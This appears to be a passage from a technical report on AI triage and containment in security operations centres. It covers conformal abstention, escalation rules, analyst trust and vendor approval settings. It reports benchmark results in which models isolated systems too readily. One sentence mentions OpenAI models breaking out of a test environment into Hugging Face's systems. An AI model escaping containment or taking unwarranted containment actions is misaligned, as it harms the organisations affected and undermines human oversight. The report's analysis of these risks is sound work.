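Checking the target did not make a model less likely to be wrong. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 checked most often and had the highest rates of wrong containment. The measure of checking gives credit for retrieving trusted evidence that mentions the target, whatever that evidence shows, so a model could get credit for querying a server's logs, find only routine activity and isolate the server anyway. The rate of wrong containment counts episodes rather than actions, so models that take more actions have more chances to be wrong. GPT-5.2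 Codex had the lowest ratio of wrong to correct actions, about 0.2, compared with about 0.8 for Opus 4.6.

Forty episodes per model are too few to separate models with similar results. GPT-5.2 was wrong in 33 of 40 (95% interval about 68% to 91%) and Sonnet 4.5 in 18 of 40 (about 31% to 60%), so the gap between those two is probably real. The difference between 37 episodes for Sonnet 4.6 and 39 for Opus 4.6 is too small to mean much. The models also worked under unequal conditions. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) reports that every reply was limited to 600 tokens, and that Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering by default while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not. All eight models now have successors.

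A real attack was under way in the episodes and something did need containing, so the write-up's opening is misleading when it describes them as ones that the models "should have left alone". The results therefore show that models contain too much during an attack, but not how often they would isolate machines when there is no attack.

The scoring did not penalise inaction, which could also be a serious mistake. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in every one. Earlier containment might not have changed that because, according to the write-up, the attack in its example episode advances regardless of what the defender does.

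Barnes also used the scores to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. After training, it contained something in 75% of episodes and something harmless in 70%. *frontier security agents lack restraint* proposes rewarding models for checking the target before they act. With the current measure, a model could earn that reward by running one query on the target and then containing it regardless of the result.

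### Closing and containing too readily

The agents in ALERT-BENCH closed alerts too readily, while those in OpenSec contained systems too readily. Different models and tasks may explain the contrast. In ALERT-BENCH, 82% of alerts were harmless and the agent could only close or escalate them. In OpenSec, an attack was always in progress and the agent had tools for stopping it. A model that defaults to the usual answer for its situation would make both mistakes, but neither experiment tested the same models on both tasks, so this explanation is untested.

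A rule that reduces missed attacks can also lead to unnecessary containment. AIDA's investigator is prompted to prefer a verdict of "true positive" when an alert shows signs of an attacker's tools but the searches find little else. That is sensible when the verdict sends the alert to an analyst, but if it automatically isolated a server, the rule would encourage the kind of action that OpenSec penalises. A SOC should therefore set separate evidence requirements for closing an alert, isolating a laptop and isolating a server.

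Requiring more evidence both to close an alert and to contain a system leaves more cases that meet neither requirement. Neither AIDA nor OpenSec handles those cases well. AIDA's judge needs evidence of malice to escalate an alert and grounds for believing it harmless to close it, but must choose an outcome by the third round even if it has neither. OpenSec's models can investigate, contain or submit a report, but they cannot ask a person. A SOC that requires evidence for both closing and containing needs to let its AI system escalate cases that meet neither requirement.

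## Abstaining from response plans with a statistical bound on error

Two numbers describe a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = P(answered)

selective risk = P(wrong | answered).

A system can keep its selective risk very low by answering only the easiest cases, so a SOC also needs to know its coverage, the share of cases it answers. Risk and coverage move together, as the overconfident system in the earlier calibration example shows. Suppose that system, which rated 1,600 invented alerts, isolates every machine whose alert it rates at or above a chosen probability and passes the other alerts to an analyst.

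| Isolate at or above | Machines isolated | Harmless among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong isolations as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 24 | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 180 | 69 | 11% | 38% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 300 | 147 | 19% | 49% | 9.2% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. An operator can choose any point on the curve by moving the threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a model trained to abstain has a single fixed answer rate, and therefore compares such models with threshold-based systems at the same coverage. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes that evaluations of deployed LLM systems include risk–coverage results and the number of cases passed to people.

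The last column of the table is coverage multiplied by selective risk, and it looks much more reassuring than selective risk alone. At the 80% threshold, 38% of isolations are wrong, but only 4.3% of all alerts end in a wrong isolation, so a vendor could truthfully claim an error rate below 5% for this system.

### Conformal calibration

A threshold tuned on past cases may do worse on new ones, especially if there were few past cases. Conformal calibration accounts for this by using the ranked scores of past cases to set a cutoff with a stated bound on error. It comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005.

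Suppose a SOC has 19 past proposals that turned out to be wrong, each with a score that is higher the more willing the system was to act. The SOC sets its cutoff at the highest of these scores and accepts only new proposals that score above it. If the next wrong proposal is of the same kind as the other 19, it has a one-in-20 chance of scoring highest of the 20, so the chance that the SOC accepts it is at most 5%.

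With *n* wrong proposals and a bound of κ, the cutoff is the *k*th lowest score, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − κ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If *k* is larger than *n*, there are too few cases to support the bound and the system must always abstain. A 5% bound needs at least 19 wrong proposals, and a 1% bound needs at least 99.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be probabilities, let alone calibrated ones. (Despite its name, conformal calibration doesn't make stated probabilities match observed frequencies.) The argument does require the past and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell from the scores which case was new. Cases drawn at random from the same stream of incidents meet this condition, but cases from before and after a change in attackers' methods may not.

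The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the SOC might have collected. With 100 cases and a 5% target, there is a 90% chance that the one cutoff in use accepts between about 2% and 9% of wrong proposals (calculated).

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied these ideas to language models, using a held-out calibration set to limit errors while abstaining as rarely as possible. Tuning a threshold on held-out data does not by itself guarantee a bound on error. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its acceptance thresholds on held-out data but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for the error rate among accepted answers.

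### Predictions that have to agree

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use conformal calibration to decide when an LLM should abstain from recommending a response action. The system builds a recovery plan one action at a time. At each step, the LLM proposes *N* possible next actions. For each one, the same LLM predicts *T*ᵢ, the recovery time that would remain afterwards, counted in further actions. If *T̄* is the average prediction, the consistency of the proposals is

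λ = exp(−(β/*N*) Σ(*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²).

The score λ is 1 when all the predictions are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The constant β controls how fast it falls. If λ is at or below a cutoff γ, the system abstains. Otherwise it recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery time.

The experiments use *N* = 3, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, which is a very strict combination.

| Predicted remaining actions | Consistency | Result |
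|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 1 | Accept |
| 5, 5, 6 | 0.82 | Abstain |
| 10, 12, 11 | 0.55 | Abstain |
| 5, 60, 120 | About 0 | Abstain |

To pass the cutoff, all three predictions must be the same if they are whole numbers. Fractional predictions can differ slightly if their standard deviation is below about 0.34 actions (calculated). The last two rows are the paper's own examples. Hammar and colleagues present 10, 12 and 11 as similar estimates from a model that predicts all three actions will be effective, but their cutoff would reject these estimates.

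The formula compares only the predicted times and ignores the actions. Three different proposals, such as "isolate the database server", "block the attacker's address" and "update the firewall rules", get a perfect score if the model predicts five remaining actions after each. Three identical proposals with predictions of 5, 5 and 6 would fail. The paper notes that a SOC could add requirements to the score, such as keeping a service available to customers.

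When the system abstains, it gets feedback on the action it would have recommended. The feedback could come from a security expert or from trying the action on a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network). The system adds this feedback to the LLM's prompt and asks for three new proposals, repeating the process until a set of proposals passes.

### Setting the cutoff from 100 bad proposals

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected time remaining to recover. Examples are patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist and shutting down a component unrelated to the attack. The shutdown makes recovery longer because somebody has to undo it.

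To set the cutoff, the researchers prompted the LLM with example incidents and checked its proposals by hand. They collected 100 sets in which the action the system would have chosen was hallucinated. For a 5% bound, (100 + 1) × 0.95 is 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so the cutoff is the 96th lowest consistency score. A new hallucinated case has a 5 in 101 chance of scoring above it, or just under 5%. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.9 based on these scores.

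This method fails if the model's predictions often all agree when they are wrong. If the predictions had been identical in five or more of the 100 bad cases, the 96th score would have been 1. The system would then have abstained every time, because no score can exceed 1.

### What the 5% refers to

The calibration set contains only hallucinated cases, so the bound limits the chance that the system accepts a proposal, given that the proposal is hallucinated. An analyst looking at a recommendation needs the selective risk, which is the chance that a proposal is hallucinated, given that the system accepted it. The paper's phrase "hallucination probability" makes it easy to confuse the two.

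Bayes' rule converts one to the other. Let *h* be the share of proposals that are hallucinated, κ the share of those that pass, and *q* the share of good proposals that pass. Then

P(hallucinated | accepted) = *h*κ / (*h*κ + (1 − *h*)*q*).

With κ at 5%, if half of all proposals are hallucinated and 80% of good ones pass, 2.5% of all proposals are hallucinated and accepted, and 40% are good and accepted. The selective risk is 2.5/42.5, or about 5.9%. The table gives the result for other invented values at the same κ.

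| Share of proposals hallucinated | Selective risk if 80% of good ones pass | Selective risk if 20% of good ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |

The same 5% bound can hold whether almost every recommendation is sound or half of them are useless. A strict cutoff can increase the selective risk if it rejects a larger share of good proposals than of bad ones. To estimate its selective risk, a SOC would have to check a sample of good proposals as well as bad ones, and estimate how common each kind is in its own incidents.

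### Trying again until something passes

The bound covers a single attempt, but the system keeps trying until a set of proposals passes. If the model makes five hallucinated proposals in a row and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Repeated attempts do the most harm in incidents where the model cannot produce a good proposal. Suppose that in half of all incidents every proposal is hallucinated, and in the other half every proposal is good and has an 80% chance of passing. After one attempt, 5.9% of accepted actions are hallucinated, as before. After up to five attempts, almost all the incidents with good proposals have an accepted action, but so do 23% of those with hallucinated proposals, and the selective risk rises to about 18%. With no limit on attempts, every incident eventually gets an accepted action and half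 of those actions are hallucinated, so the cutoff only causes delay.

This calculation leaves out the feedback, which is supposed to make each attempt better than the last. Hammar and colleagues prove that the loop eventually settles on the best action, under strong assumptions. The LLM must choose each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the feedback so far, and the feedback must be accurate on average. Nothing in an LLM's training ensures the first condition. Feedback also complicates the bound, because the calibration cases must resemble proposals made after several rounds of feedback as well as first attempts.

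The paper suggests that an operator could interrupt the loop if it doesn't converge within about two to ten rounds. A SOC could instead set a limit in advance, such as five attempts, and send the case to an analyst after the fifth failure. It would then divide the permitted error among the attempts. A 1% bound on each of the five gives at most a 5% chance of letting a hallucinated action through, provided exchangeability holds for every attempt. With 100 calibration cases, a 1% bound puts the cutoff at the highest score in the set.

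Like repeated verdicts on an alert, the three predictions can agree and all be wrong. If the LLM wrongly treats the hypothetical finance laptop as the attacker's only foothold, it may propose three ways of cutting the laptop off and predict the same recovery time for each, which gives a consistency of 1. The same LLM proposes the actions and predicts their effects, so there is no independent check unless the system abstains and asks for feedback. The 5% bound accounts for such errors only at the rate they occurred among the calibration cases, so every bad proposal might pass in a type of incident that the model consistently gets wrong.

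### Results on 25 incidents

The researchers tested the system on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, using a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They compared it with three much larger general-purpose models from 2025. On average, the system's plans took 12.02 actions to complete a recovery, compared with 16.21 for the next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

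The paper measures "recovery time" in actions, not minutes. In one test incident, ransomware has infected a server and the ideal plan has six actions. Disconnecting the server counts as one action, and so does upgrading every server on the network from Windows XP. The count also excludes time spent obtaining feedback. A plan with fewer actions could therefore take longer to carry out.

Abstention reduced the average hallucination probability from 0.06 to 0.02, a smaller reduction than the 5% bound would suggest. If 6% of proposals were hallucinated, and the filter passed 5% of those and 80% of the good ones, only about 0.4% of accepted actions should have been hallucinated (calculated). The filter may have passed more than 5% of the bad proposals or rejected most of the good ones. The test incidents may also have differed from those used for calibration.

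The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. In practice, each request would require testing on a digital twin or interrupting an expert, and about half of that effort would be wasted. In the experiments, the feedback was a written explanation of why an action would or wouldn't work. The larger models wrote their plans without this help, so the comparison with them doesn't isolate the value of abstaining. Removing both the feedback and the selection of the action with the shortest predicted recovery raised the average number of actions from 12 to 21.

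### The 2025 method

An earlier system from the same researchers, described in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), does not abstain. They fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 incidents paired with response plans. The system looks up current information about the threats named in the logs, proposes three actions, simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each, and picks the action with the shortest average recovery. It picks one even if all three are bad or the predictions vary widely.

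Its statistical bound works differently. The researchers sample *L* actions from the model and check by hand what share are hallucinated. If that share is *h̄* and the model's true rate is *h*, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(*h* ≥ *h̄* + ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²*L*).

With *L* = 30, as in the paper, ε must be about 0.28 for 99% confidence. If 3 of the 30 actions were hallucinated in a hypothetical test, the researchers could conclude only that the true hallucination rate was below about 38%. The chance that three independent proposals are all hallucinated would then be below 0.38³, or about 5%.

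That covers only the case where there is no good action to choose. When there is one, the system can recognise it only if the LLM's predictions are accurate enough to tell good actions from bad. In theory, the chance of a hallucinated action should fall exponentially as the number of proposals rises, but in the experiments it fell roughly linearly. Hammar and colleagues take this as a sign that the theory's conditions were not fully met, and attribute it to running only three simulations per action. They advise that in most cases a person should check the system's recommendations before anyone carries them out, and name conformal abstention as a way to tighten the bound.

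The 2025 system averaged 13.46 actions, against the same 16.21 for Gemini. Adding abstention and feedback therefore saved about 1.4 actions, compared with a standard deviation of 1.1 across five runs of the 2025 system. The 2025 system already had most of the advantage over the larger models. Without fine-tuning, it needed almost 26 actions.

### Conformal rules for security alerts

Other researchers have applied conformal calibration to alerts, where cases with known outcomes are easier to collect than hand-checked response plans. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested a rule by which a fast model closes a web request, raises an alert or escalates the request for closer examination. They calibrated the closing threshold on attacks alone, so that the rule should close at most 5% of them. This is the same kind of bound as the one on response plans, but it suits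 the decision better because a SOC wants to limit the share of attacks that the system closes.

The rule closed between 1.2% and 5.9% of attacks of familiar types, depending on the model. The amount of work it created varied far more, because a conformal rule can compensate for a poor model only by escalating or raising alerts on more cases. It did so for 0.9% of harmless requests with the model that best separated attacks from normal traffic, and for 32.6% with one of the weaker models.

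Exchangeability matters just as much in practice. When training and calibration both excluded attacks that try to reach files outside a website's folder, the rule closed 65% of those attacks with one of the models.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, used conformal calibration to label attacks with techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Knowing the technique helps determine the right response. For each alert, the system lists every technique whose probability is above a cutoff. If the list contains exactly one technique, the system assigns it automatically; otherwise, it leaves the alert to an analyst.

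The bound limits the share of all attack alerts that receive a wrong automatic label, which is the last column of the table at the start of this section. Li shows that this bound guarantees little by itself. The share equals coverage multiplied by selective risk, so a system that never assigns a label satisfies any bound, and one that labels 5% of alerts could get every label wrong and still satisfy a 5% bound. Li therefore also requires a minimum coverage. If a system labels at least 80% of alerts and wrong labels make up at most 5% of all alerts, then at most 6.25% of its labels are wrong (0.05/0.8).

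Li tested six open LLMs on three public datasets at four error targets. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the rule met its target on all five random splits of the data. At the 5% target, the systems correctly labelled 83.4% of alerts on average. The task was easier than real triage, since every alert was an attack and the systems had only four techniques to choose from.

Allowing more errors did not always increase automation. At a 20% target, the share of alerts with correct labels fell to 74.5%. A looser target raises the probability a technique needs to be listed. For some alerts, no technique reaches that probability, so the system defers them. For one combination of model and dataset, a simple threshold tuned on the calibration cases did at least as well as the conformal rule, but without a guarantee.

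The averages also don't show a case in which the bound held but many of the labels were wrong. On a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, Gemma-2 9B mislabeled 3.6% of alerts on average, within the 5% target, but correctly labeled only 6.3%. These figures imply that more than a third of its automatic labels were wrong and that it left about 90% of alerts to analysts.

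## Handing uncertain cases to human analysts

An escalation rule determines what happens when an AI system leaves a case undecided. The rule must specify what triggers escalation, which analyst receives the case, what evidence the analyst gets, how long the analyst has to respond, and what the system does if nobody answers. The table shows an invented rule for the laptop and the production server from the earlier cost example.

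| Part of the rule | Finance laptop | Production server |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Malice probability of 0.6% to 18% | Malice probability of 0.6% to 91%, or missing sign-in logs |
| Recipient | Any analyst on shift | Senior analyst on call, then the server's owner |
| Evidence attached | The command, the user's recent activity, searches that failed | The same, plus what an outage would interrupt |
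| Time allowed | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| If nobody answers | Isolate above 6% | Isolate above 71%, otherwise call the next person |

The last row needs its own calculation because, once the time has run out, the only choices are to isolate the machine or leave it alone. By then the attacker has done 2,000 of the possible 10,000 in damage, so isolation can prevent at most 8,000. The thresholds for isolation are therefore 500/8,500, or 6%, for the laptop and 20,000/28,000, or 71%, for the server. If nobody replies to a 90% alert about the server, isolating it costs 2,000 on average, while treating the silence as a refusal costs 7,200.

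The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends that AI agents stop and escalate by default when they are uncertain. Stopping is a safe default for most software, but during an attack it leaves the intruder connected, so a SOC also needs what the last row of the table describes. The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. The experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju support this advice, since models that chose when to escalate had widely different thresholds.

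### Triggers other than low confidence

A rule based only on confidence misses cases where the system is confidently wrong. MalConv, the malware classifier described earlier, gave scores above 0.999 to many harmless files built with tools it had not seen in training. A separate check for unfamiliar patterns could have sent those files to an analyst.

Irreversible actions are another reason to ask an analyst. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends human approval for destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system or rolling back its data. Under the joint guidance from the six agencies, a system would also hold any request to delete logs until a person approved it. Deleting logs is especially risky because it can destroy the evidence that would show the deletion was a mistake.

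A SOC may also want a person to approve every action on a critical asset, such as a domain controller, even though a high threshold should in theory protect it. The damage from an outage there is hard to estimate, and a single mistake could stop the whole company. This rule requires an up-to-date list of critical assets.

Conflicting evidence and missing evidence can both produce a probability near 50%, but analysts need to handle them differently. If the holiday calendar shows that an administrator is away while the change calendar shows her updating the server, a phone call may resolve the conflict. If the server's logs stopped arriving ten minutes before the alert, an analyst has to find out why, because intruders sometimes switch off security software and the gap could be a sign of an attack.

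### How staffing limits the threshold

Every trigger adds work. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, escalates 5% of them and spends 10 minutes on each. It needs 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, of analysts' time a day. If an analyst can spend six hours of a shift on reviews, that takes 14 analysts. A SOC with six analysts can review 216 cases, or about 2.2% of its alerts, however many the cost formula would send them. (All these figures are invented.)

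Even 14 analysts would struggle, because alerts arrive unevenly. For one analyst, with cases that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, queueing theory gives the average wait as

wait = average time per case × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the analyst's time that reviews take up. With 10-minute cases, the wait is 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and more than three hours at 95%. Analysts who share one queue keep waits shorter, but waits still rise steeply as they approach full capacity. A SOC that keeps its analysts busy all day therefore also gives attackers more time.

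If 500 cases arrive each day and analysts can finish only 400, the backlog grows by 100 a day until they hurry or skip cases. Hurrying can be the worse choice. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the escalated cases are attacks, and that a careful analyst recognises 90% of them and a hurried one 70%. Careful reviews of 400 randomly chosen cases would catch 18 attacks, while hurried reviews of all 500 would catch 17 or 18 and probably cause more needless isolations. Skipping the least suspicious 100 cases instead of a random 100 should do better still. The real loss from hurrying will differ between teams. Long queues may also do lasting harm, as Albanese and colleagues link the repeated handling of mostly false alarms to fatigue and to analysts finding the work unfulfilling.

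When the queue is full, the three-choice cost formula shows which cases to stop sending to analysts. Reviewing one case then means not reviewing another, so a review costs more than the analyst's wages. Suppose the cost rises from 50 to 400. A review of the laptop is worth at most 381, so the SOC should stop asking analysts about laptops and have the AI system isolate any with a malice probability above 5%. Reviewing the server is still worthwhile when its malice probability is between 5% and 89%. An overloaded SOC should therefore automate its cheap, reversible actions first and keep its analysts for the expensive ones.

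### Learning to defer

Sending analysts the cases about which the AI system is least sure assumes that they will do better on those cases. Sometimes they won't. If the logs don't show what a script did, the analyst may be guessing too. A method called learning to defer estimates both the machine's error and the person's, and escalates a case only if the person is enough of an improvement to justify the review. If *e*_AI and *e*_H are the chances that the AI system and the analyst get case *x* wrong, *C* is the cost of an error and *r* the cost of the review, the rule is to defer when

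*C* × (*e*_AI(*x*) − *e*_H(*x*)) > *r*.

In this invented example an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 50.

| Case | AI error | Analyst error | Saving before review cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled script, no record of what it did | 40% | 38% | 20 | AI decides |
| New account copies a customer database | 25% | 5% | 200 | Analyst decides |
| Repeat of a known phishing email | 3% | 4% | −10 | AI decides |

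A rule based on the AI system's confidence would send the scrambled script to the analyst first. Learning to defer sends the database case instead, because the analyst may know that the company is moving to a new billing system. If there isn't time to review every case that passes the test, the SOC can rank them by the saving per minute of review. When missed attacks and needless isolations have different costs, the SOC should compare the expected cost of the analyst's mistakes with that of the AI system's, rather than comparing their error rates.

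The analyst's error rate is the difficult part to estimate. CrowdStrike's second model leaves it out and estimates only how likely the first model is to be wrong. To learn where analysts do better than the AI, a SOC needs cases with known outcomes that analysts judged without seeing the AI's verdict. If the SOC treats the analysts' own labels as the truth, their measured error is zero and the rule defers too many cases to them. Error rates also vary between analysts and probably rise when the queue is long, so a rule learned in a quiet month could send analysts too many cases in a busy one.

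### Displaying uncertainty

When a case reaches an analyst, the screen has to show why the system was unsure. A number such as 85% is compact and easy to compare with a threshold, but the label must make clear whether it is the probability that the activity is malicious or the system's confidence in its verdict.

Words such as "likely" are quicker to read than numbers but less precise. One analyst might take "very likely" to mean 80% and another 95%, and the server's isolation threshold lies between the two. A SOC that uses such words should define each as a range of probabilities and avoid ranges that straddle a threshold.

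A numerical range can reflect a shortage of past cases or unchecked evidence in the current one. In the earlier calibration table, 55 of the 100 alerts rated at 80% were attacks, so the true frequency for such alerts could plausibly be from about 45% to 64% (a calculated 95% interval). More past cases would narrow that range. The earlier alert stood at 60% because nobody had read the script, and displaying "5% to 95%" for it would not show that one quick check could settle the case.

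A plain statement of what the system did not check is often more useful than either range because the analyst then knows what to do next. For the laptop, it could read: "No software rollout was planned. Network records from 10:00 to 11:00 never arrived. The script has not been read." The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors how their products communicate low confidence and incomplete information.

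### Experiments with analysts

There is little direct evidence on how these displays affect security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* reports few studies of their effect on escalation decisions, particularly where one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, reports a controlled study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four displays. The "what if" display showed which change in the facts would have altered the AI's recommendation.

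| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Changed initial judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The display that showed only confidence did worst, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. Adding an optional reason raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and added less than a second per alert. This is some evidence against showing a confidence percentage alone, but each accuracy figure comes from only 96 decisions (calculated), and participants spent 20 seconds on an alert, which is too short for a full investigation.

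The study also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong. Participants may have done better because a persuasive display led them to accept more good advice. If so, it could also lead them to accept bad advice. The paper calls its trust score "trust calibration", but the score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a high score doesn't show that the trust was deserved. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically and describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

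Automation bias means relying too heavily on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the tool did not flag. In a SOC, needlessly isolating a server on the AI's advice is an error of commission. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, participants were less diligent about "harmless" emails, which suggests a risk of errors of omission.

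Most of the other evidence comes from outside security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and task monitoring made both kinds of error with older automated systems, and studies have found automation bias with AI in medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. People can also trust a system too little. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human adviser after seeing it make a mistake. It also cites studies suggesting that experienced decision-makers are less inclined to follow algorithmic advice. In a SOC, junior analysts could therefore accept too many recommendations while senior analysts ignore good ones.

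According to *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on AI less in AI-assisted decisions when they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The paper also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. If that applies to SOCs, a link to the log record that supports a verdict should help more than a fluent paragraph explaining the verdict.

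Withholding the AI's view can backfire, however. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes an AI assistant for investigating intrusion alerts, warns that delayed recommendations may lead experienced analysts to rely on the AI too little. Its assistant shows evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend an answer. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant, built by researchers working inside a SOC, that gathers evidence and drafts reports but leaves the final decision to the analyst. Other analysts used it during the last four months of the study. They were experienced and used it voluntarily, so the deployment is weak evidence of how a new analyst would treat its advice on a busy night.

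### Steps between acting and waiting

A SOC can reduce the risk of waiting by taking a smaller step while the analyst reviews the case. It might require the user to sign in again with a second factor, remove an account's administrator rights for an hour, or block a server's connections to unfamiliar addresses while customers continue to use it. Microsoft says its software can similarly contain a user by blocking a suspect account's activity on protected devices without disabling the account.

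Suppose an interim measure costs *k* if the activity is harmless and prevents a share *s* of the harm from delay, *d*. Taking the measure and then asking costs less than asking alone when

*p* > *k* / (*k* + *sd*).

For the production server, let *k* be 200 and *s* be 70% (both invented). With *d* at 2,000, the measure is worthwhile at probabilities above 200/1,600, or 12.5%. It also raises the threshold for isolating the server without approval from 91% to about 97%, because waiting is less dangerous with the measure in place. The SOC can therefore leave more of the expensive decisions to people.

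Extra authentication may also produce evidence. An intruder who has only a stolen password should fail the second check, while the real user usually passes. A pass is weaker evidence if the intruder controls the user's laptop and can continue after the user signs in. A request could also go unanswered because the user is asleep. Automated accounts that run backups or payments have nobody to answer it, so requiring another sign-in may effectively shut the service down.

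### How three products divide the decision

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption acts first and lets people reverse the action afterwards. It can isolate devices and disable accounts once it has linked enough signals into a single incident. The "confidence level" in Microsoft's documentation refers to the 99% precision mentioned earlier, not the probability that a particular device is under attack. The company tests new detectors without letting them act, releases them gradually and has experts review the results.

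Microsoft's documentation gives no rate of missed attacks and doesn't break the 99% down by type of action, so customers can't tell whether disabling an account is as reliable as isolating a laptop. They can exclude particular users, devices and addresses, although Microsoft advises against it. According to Microsoft's configuration page, attack disruption runs without manual approval even at the "semi" automation level, so the name could mislead an administrator who expects to approve each containment.

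According to CrowdStrike's product page, *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, Charlotte AI gives each detection a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation, and takes no automated response action by default. Customers choose which actions run automatically and which need approval. They can also set confidence thresholds, according to a speaker quoted in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025). The product page doesn't recommend values for these thresholds.

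CrowdStrike advertises an accuracy of more than 98%, which a footnote defines as agreement with the decisions of its own managed-response team. The company doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If 2% of the detections in a queue were malicious, a system that called everything harmless would also agree with a perfect team 98% of the time. The July 2026 study by Khanna and colleagues at the same company is more informative because it gives precision and recall for each verdict. Its classifier was right only 82.6% of the time. The advertised figure may describe a different system or an easier mix of detections.

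CrowdStrike (2025) says its product saves more than 40 hours a week on average, which it calculates by multiplying the number of alerts triaged by five minutes. At that rate, 40 hours corresponds to 480 alerts. The calculation doesn't subtract the time spent checking the AI's verdicts, so a SOC that keeps human review should expect to save less.

SentinelOne's Purple AI applies a threshold at an earlier stage, starting an investigation when a threat crosses a level set by the customer, according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026). The resulting verdict can then start an automated response or prompt an analyst with recommended actions, depending on how much autonomy the customer allows, according to SentinelOne's June 2026 announcement. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't establish that there is enough evidence to isolate anything.

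In August the company announced that customers could decide where the system acts alone and where it waits for approval. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. Neither announcement gives a threshold value or an error rate. The number of investigations is evidence that customers use the product, but it doesn't measure how many of its verdicts are right.

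### Official guidance on approval

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released joint guidance that advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require a person's approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. It also advises them to classify each action by its likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. The AI's stated confidence is not among these criteria, so a high-impact action would still need approval even if the AI reported 99% certainty.

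The Australian guidance on cyber defence, from the same month, leaves more room for automatic containment but is ambiguous. It calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and also permits autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the first rule would require approval each time, while the second would let a SOC approve laptop isolation once, in advance. Advance approval fits better with the guidance's suggestion that AI could run several response procedures at machine speed. In uncertain cases, the guidance has the AI propose containment and human responders review the proposal.

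The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to give agents more autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. Its statement, issued on 24 July, followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The directorate did not specify how much evidence would justify each increase in autonomy, and neither of the May documents gives a numerical threshold.

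A SOC can turn this advice into a list of permissions, with a separate decision for each kind of action. The entries below are for the invented company.

| Action | What the AI system may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Act alone | Checks a sample |
| Isolate a laptop for 30 minutes | Act alone | Reviews each case afterwards |
| Disable an administrator's account | Recommend | Approves first |
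| Delete emails from mailboxes | Recommend | Approves first and keeps a copy |

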